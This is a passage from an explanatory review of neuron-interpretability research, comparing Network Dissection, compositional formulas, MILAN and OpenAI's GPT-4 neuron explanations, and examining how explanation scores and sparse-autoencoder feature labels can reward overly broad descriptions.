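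When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand, they judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full activation range. This is compatible with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found, because the test is much stricter. A unit counts as polysemantic unless the formulas for all five groups are related. La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgements are subjective and that the figure is only a rough indication. The safest reading is that many units with a coherent theme at their highest activations respond to something else at lower ones.

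The weakest activations had the highest scores, with a mean IoU of 0.27 against 0.09 for the strongest, but their formulas were mostly combinations of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and got this kind of formula at every activation level, so these are the labels the search returns by default when a unit has learned nothing. They can score well because they cover so many positions. Two unrelated masks that each cover half of all positions have an IoU of about 0.33.

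This control supports the original method. In the trained ResNet-18, stock formulas made up 93% of the labels for the weakest group, 37% for the next, and none for the two strongest. It is therefore unlikely that the search would produce the strongest groups' formulas about sports fields and vineyards whatever network it was given.

### Units that respond to sentences

Mu and Andreas also applied their method to a language task called *natural language inference*. A model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Suppose the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The premise entails that at least three people are on the dock and contradicts the claim that she takes no money for her sticks. The claim that she is supporting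 her family is neutral.

The model had learned from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their habits left clues to the answers. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that did well even though it saw only the hypothesis. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that 99.7% of hypotheses containing "nobody" were contradictions.

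Mu and Andreas looked for such shortcuts in the 1,024 units of the model's last hidden layer. Each unit gives one activation per sentence pair, not a map of positions, and counted as "on" when that activation was above zero. The concepts were simpler than Broden's. They covered whether a given common word or part of speech appeared in the premise or the hypothesis, and how many words the two sentences shared. An extra operator let a formula include the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

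Many units matched the shortcuts. Unit 39 responded to "nobody" in the hypothesis, with a few exclusions, with an IoU of 0.465. Unit 15 responded to words such as "sitting", "eating" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis, and made the model more likely to predict contradiction. Unit 99 responded when more than 75% of the words overlapped, and made a prediction of entailment more likely.

IoU is harder to interpret here than in the image network. Unit 473 had one of the highest scores shown, 0.586, yet Mu and Andreas list it as unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes three words from the hypothesis, so it is almost certainly true of nearly every pair. If a formula were true of every pair, its IoU would equal the share of pairs for which the unit is on. A unit that is on most of the time can therefore score well with an uninformative label.

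### When better-explained units go with worse accuracy

Mu and Andreas tested whether units with good explanations help a model by measuring the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that activated each unit. Accuracy rose with the unit's IoU in the image network (r = 0.31) but fell in the language model (r = −0.60). IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy in the image network and 36% in the language model.

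The concepts available to the search explain the difference. In a scene network, they are mostly objects and places that help identify a scene. In the language model, they are individual words and word overlap, which are too crude to determine whether one sentence implies another. A language-model unit with a high IoU, meaning that a formula in this vocabulary describes it well, is therefore probably following a shortcut. A unit that does something more sophisticated would get a low score because the vocabulary can't express it.

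A shortcut lowers accuracy only where it fails, and the "nobody" shortcut almost never fails within SNLI, so it is a poor example of this effect. The lower accuracy is more likely to come from less reliable clues. *HypoNLI* found, for example, that 85.2% of hypotheses mentioning "video games" were contradictions, so always predicting contradiction for them would be wrong 14.8% of the time.

The image result also depends on the choice of images. Makinwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on a ResNet-18 with three-concept formulas, using only images where the unit was on and the formula was true. IoU correlated with accuracy at 0.12, while detection accuracy correlated with it at 0.49. A positive relationship in vision seems plausible, but r = 0.31 isn't a stable measure of its strength.

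### Changing an answer with a formula

If a formula describes what a unit responds to, it should help someone change the model's answer on purpose. Mu and Andreas took a premise about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". The model correctly classified the pair as an entailment. They then changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which made the right answer neutral, since the premise doesn't rule out other cooks. The model answered contradiction, as expected from unit 39, whose output weights favour contradiction over the other two answers.

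The formula for unit 39 made the right prediction, but the SNLI statistics alone would have given the same one. In an image example, one unit that contributed to the answer "clean room" also responded to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Hardly anyone would guess that from the training data, so it is stronger evidence for the formulas than the SNLI example. Pasting in an igloo did not work consistently on three other networks trained on the same scenes, which suggests that the formula described a quirk of this network.

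How often such edits succeed remains unknown, because Mu and Andreas report only a handful of chosen successes. A conference reviewer complained that this part of their paper offered tantalising examples but no large-scale measurements.

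## What did these findings give reason to expect of GPT-4's explanations?

In early 2023, research on image networks gave some reason for optimism about GPT-4's explanations. Many units seemed to have a meaning that people could name, and a richer vocabulary looked likely to capture more of them. But the research also suggested that many units are polysemantic or follow something that no available word covers, and that a match between a unit and a concept is only a correlation until someone tests it by intervening. Mu and Andreas also warned that explanations written by black-box models can themselves be uninterpretable and error-prone. They mainly meant explanations of a model's decisions, but the worry applies equally to explanations of neurons.

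### From a fixed list to free text

Image researchers had moved to free-text descriptions before GPT-4. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short phrase for each unit. The older methods influenced this work. Its authors include David Bau, who had worked on Network Dissection, and Jacob Andreas, who had worked on compositional explanations, and the paper compares MILAN with both methods.

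The researchers first collected human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven image models. For each unit, three crowd workers saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and described what the regions had in common. A captioning model then learned to produce such descriptions. For a new unit with active regions $E$, MILAN picks the description $d$ with the highest value of

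$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \quad \lambda = 0.2$$

The first term is high if people would be likely to describe these regions that way. The second lowers the score of phrases that people use for many different units, so a specific description can beat a generic one. Free text can also express relations such as "near", for which Mu and Andreas's formulas have no operator. For example, one unit responded to grass near animals but not to grass alone.

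On four networks that MILAN had not seen in training, its descriptions were closer to human ones than the older methods' labels were. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25 and compositional formulas only 0.01 to 0.03. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the formulas' low scores to a smaller vocabulary and to the formulas' complexity. The format probably matters too, since a string of ORs and NOTs doesn't read like a human description. MILAN, by contrast, was trained on the same kind of text it was scored against. The scores are therefore decent evidence that a larger vocabulary helps, but weak evidence that formulas are worse descriptions.

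MILAN also made the sort of mistakes Mu and Andreas had warned about. It described brass instruments as "noodle dishes", and it left out the cupcakes when describing a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues caution that the captioning model may behave unexpectedly on images unlike its training data.

CLIP-Dissect, the method behind the vision-transformer results above, did not use human descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), who introduced it, criticised both older methods for relying on expensive pixel annotations and a fixed list of concepts. They judged CLIP-Dissect's labels a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. They expected the method to improve as general-purpose models improved, without new annotation.

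### How OpenAI scored GPT-4's explanations

OpenAI had a similar hope for language models. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied a three-step method to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads text excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, along with its activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and writes a short explanation.
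2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

This scoring method resembles Network Dissection, which also judges a label by how well it matches a unit's activations, but the similarity doesn't show that Network Dissection influenced it. The paper's contributions statement credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and William Saunders with the first version of the simulation and scoring. Cammarata had also co-written *Zoom In*, the study that described a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, so the team knew about the problem of polysemantic neurons.

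OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%, which is consistent with OpenAI's "over 1,000".

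Scores also fell in later layers and in larger models, which is a problem for a method meant eventually for the largest models. In *Automated Interpretability*, their class notes on the paper, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write that scores "plummet" as the model under study grows.

### Why 76%, 69% and 0.3% are not a falling series

Put next to each other, the headline results look like a collapse from 76% to 0.3%. But they answer different questions about different networks.

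| Result | Network | Units tested | Vocabulary | Test | Activations tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% interpretable (Bau and colleagues, 2017) | AlexNet, scenes | 256 in the fifth layer | Any phrase a person wrote | Raters judged the phrase valid | Strongest image patches |
| At least 18% matched (Bau and colleagues, 2020) | VGG-16, scenes | 512 in the last convolutional layer | One of 1,825 concepts | IoU of at least 0.04 | Top 1% |
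| 69% meaningful (Mu and Andreas) | ResNet-18, scenes | 128 of 512 in the last convolutional layer | Formulas of up to 10 concepts, from a list of 1,105 | The researchers' own judgement | Top 0.5% |
| 0.3% well explained (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL, text | 307,200 in all 48 layers | Any short text GPT-4 wrote | Correlation of at least 0.8 | Five excerpts with top activations and five random ones |

People wrote the phrases behind the 76%, so it isn't a success rate for automatic labelling. The 69% counts units whose strongest responses had a common theme, and a unit could be included even if its formula predicted those responses badly. Only the 0.3% requires accurate numerical predictions. Its threshold is high, a correlation of 0.8, which means that the predictions account for 64% of the variation in the activations tested.

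A rough conversion shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. If the unit and the concept are each either on or off at every position, the correlation between them can't exceed the square root of their IoU. The best units shown in the 2017 paper had an IoU of about 0.30, which allows a correlation of at most 0.55. None of them would reach OpenAI's cut-off of 0.8, so Network Dissection could have scored near 0% on that test too. The conversion isn't exact, because OpenAI used graded activations and chose half of its excerpts for their high activations, which makes a high correlation easier to get. But it is enough to show that the three percentages aren't evidence that language neurons are hundreds of times harder to explain than image units.

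### Was the problem the explanations or the neurons?

A low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation, that it simulated the neuron badly from a good explanation, or that no short explanation exists. OpenAI found signs of the first problem. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, stronger explainer models got higher scores, and scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Simulation was also a weak point. Atkinson and Feucht report that even the best simulator performed worse than humans.

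OpenAI also acknowledged the third possibility, in terms close to what the image research had suggested. A neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that humans don't understand or have no word for. The unit that responded to vertical rails was a simpler case, because "rails" was only missing from the list of concepts and anyone who knew the word could have added it. GPT-4 wasn't limited to a list, so a concept it couldn't name for lack of a word would be missing from human vocabulary too.

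The most informative experiment on this question was OpenAI's search for directions (weighted mixtures of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search starts from a random direction, and GPT-4 explains it and predicts its activations. The search then holds the predictions fixed, adjusts the weights so that the direction's real activations correlate better with the predictions, and repeats both steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

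This is compatible with the rotation experiment, in which mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. Bau and colleagues rotated at random, while OpenAI searched for good directions. A random direction is even less likely to be near a concept in GPT-2 XL than in AlexNet, because each layer has 6,400 neurons rather than 256. Individual neurons can therefore match concepts much better than random directions do and still be much worse than the best directions. Both results are consistent with training that brings some concepts closer to single neurons but leaves many spread across several.

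The gap between 0.718 and 0.147 somewhat overstates the case. The search maximised the same score used to judge it, much as Mu and Andreas's search maximised IoU, and it had thousands of weights to adjust. It also looked for individual directions that are easy to explain, so the result doesn't show how much of the layer's activity such directions would cover together. Still, it is hard to blame the low scores entirely on GPT-4's writing, because the same explainer did far better when it had something more coherent to explain.

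### Errors in the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron responds to everything the explanation covers and to nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those passages fitted the explanation.

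On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the cases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the cases the neuron responded to. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. It also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response. This is a demanding standard for explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the strongest activations, but a reasonable one if people will use the explanations to predict what neurons do. In the image network that Oikarinen and Weng studied in 2024, most of a unit's effect came from its weaker activations.

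An explanation can score 0.8 and still be wrong so often because the test excerpts may not include the cases it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of what it covers, but this lowers its score only if "2001" appears in the test excerpts. The five top excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the faulty explanation would almost always get a perfect score.

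Free-text explanations can also be vague in a way that formulas are not. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether that includes pasta. A formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" specifies which pixels it covers, given the annotations. Free text has a larger vocabulary but lacks this precision, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might suit explanations better. Mu and Andreas had already used a formal language, though a far less expressive one.

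### Do the explanations identify neurons that matter?

OpenAI said that its explanations describe correlations, could fail on unfamiliar text, and leave out how a neuron affects the model's output. For instance, a neuron that activates on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

Bills and colleagues did devise a score that takes the output into account. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's predictions shift, $D_{sim}$. It then compares this with the shift from replacing them with the neuron's average activation, $D_{mean}$:

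$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{sim}}{D_{mean}}$$

A score of 1 means the simulation preserves the model's output perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than the average. This score takes a lot of computation, and the team found that plain correlation tracked it reasonably well, so they mostly used correlation.

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations more directly. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, then giving them the activations they had for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for 27% of GPT-4's explanations. On most tasks, with the exception of numbers, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. The researchers found no task on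 which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

A third way of choosing neurons worked much better. It used no written explanations, and picked neurons that were highly active on examples of the concept and not on other tokens. This resembles Network Dissection applied to text, since it starts with known examples of a concept and looks for units that match. It had an advantage in the comparison because it used the test inputs to choose the neurons. Still, its success shows that GPT-2 XL has groups of neurons with a causal role in these concepts, though each group contains hundreds of neurons, and that GPT-4's explanations mostly failed to identify them.

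The image results were more encouraging. Switching off the 20 "tree" units in an image generator removed over half of the trees, and free-text labels have passed a similar test. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct answer written in the corner, then tested it on images with a random answer written there. They examined 1,024 units, and MILAN's descriptions of 300 of them mentioned text, words or letters. Removing just 13 of these 300 raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while removing units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than 1 point. So the use of free text doesn't fully explain Huang and colleagues' negative result. The tasks also differ a good deal, since removing a harmful shortcut requires less of a label than changing one specific answer into another.

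### Which scores can detect a bad label?

By 2025, researchers had used so many different scores that their findings were hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that methods from 19 studies, including Network Dissection's IoU, human ratings and OpenAI's correlation, all compare how active a unit is on each input with how far the concept is present in that input. The scores differ in how they make this comparison and in which inputs they include.

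The choice of inputs was critical. Raters who see only the images that activate a neuron measure what the framework calls recall, so they would accept "animal" for the "pet" neuron. Recall never fell when the test added false labels to a correct concept. Precision, the opposite measure, is how often the neuron responds when the concept is present. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" all get a perfect precision score, so precision can't rule out labels that are too narrow.

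OpenAI's version of correlation also failed, although plain correlation passed. Plain correlation uses a uniform sample of inputs, whereas OpenAI's "top-and-random" sample takes half of them from the neuron's strongest activations. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels, the top-and-random score dropped noticeably for only about 60% of real neurons, compared with more than 99% for plain correlation. The top-and-random score can miss false labels because its sample may lack counterexamples. For the pet neuron, if the top half of the sample is all dogs and cats and the random half is mostly cars and buildings, there may be no bear to show that "animal" is too broad.

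This affects the 76% from human ratings as well as OpenAI's scores, because both can reward labels that are too general. It also fits OpenAI's contributions statement, which credits Leo Gao with first observing that the explanations were overly broad. IoU, the oldest automatic score in this comparison, is one of the few that pass.

### Labelling the features of sparse autoencoders

If single neurons are poor units to explain, one response is to explain something else. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of learned directions:

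$$a \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a *feature*, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. Training keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero for any given input, which encourages each feature to represent something specific. There can be many more features than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B could easily have hundreds of millions of features.

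Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, offers a labelling method, *oai_token-act-pair*, that it attributes to OpenAI's 2023 paper. Johnny Lin adapted the method for newer models, and by 2025 the site was using it with GPT-4o. The prompts still pair each token with its activation, and some familiar weaknesses remain. One label reads "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises". In 2026, the published explanation for another feature, in GPT-2 Small, was GPT-4 Turbo output stating that ["Neuron 4"](Neuronpedia) had no activations to analyse.

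Cheaper models have made labelling practical at this scale. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Part of the saving comes from simpler scoring. A second model reads the label and decides which of several texts activate the feature, instead of predicting an activation for every token. But if the non-activating texts have nothing to do with the label, an overly broad label will pass, just as "animal" did.

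Sampling matters even more for features than for neurons, because many features are active on very few inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues found that nearly all the scores they tested could detect false labels when a unit was active on more than 10% of inputs, but many no longer could as activity became rarer. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder studies of 2023 and 2024 used a rank-based correlation with top-and-random sampling, which failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

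Later work has started to address these problems. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) uses crowd workers to evaluate neuron descriptions on more than the most activating inputs, though mainly for later layers of image models. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes systems that generate explicit hypotheses about what a feature does and test them. These systems would also represent how concepts combine, much as Mu and Andreas's formulas do. The agenda describes planned experiments rather than results.
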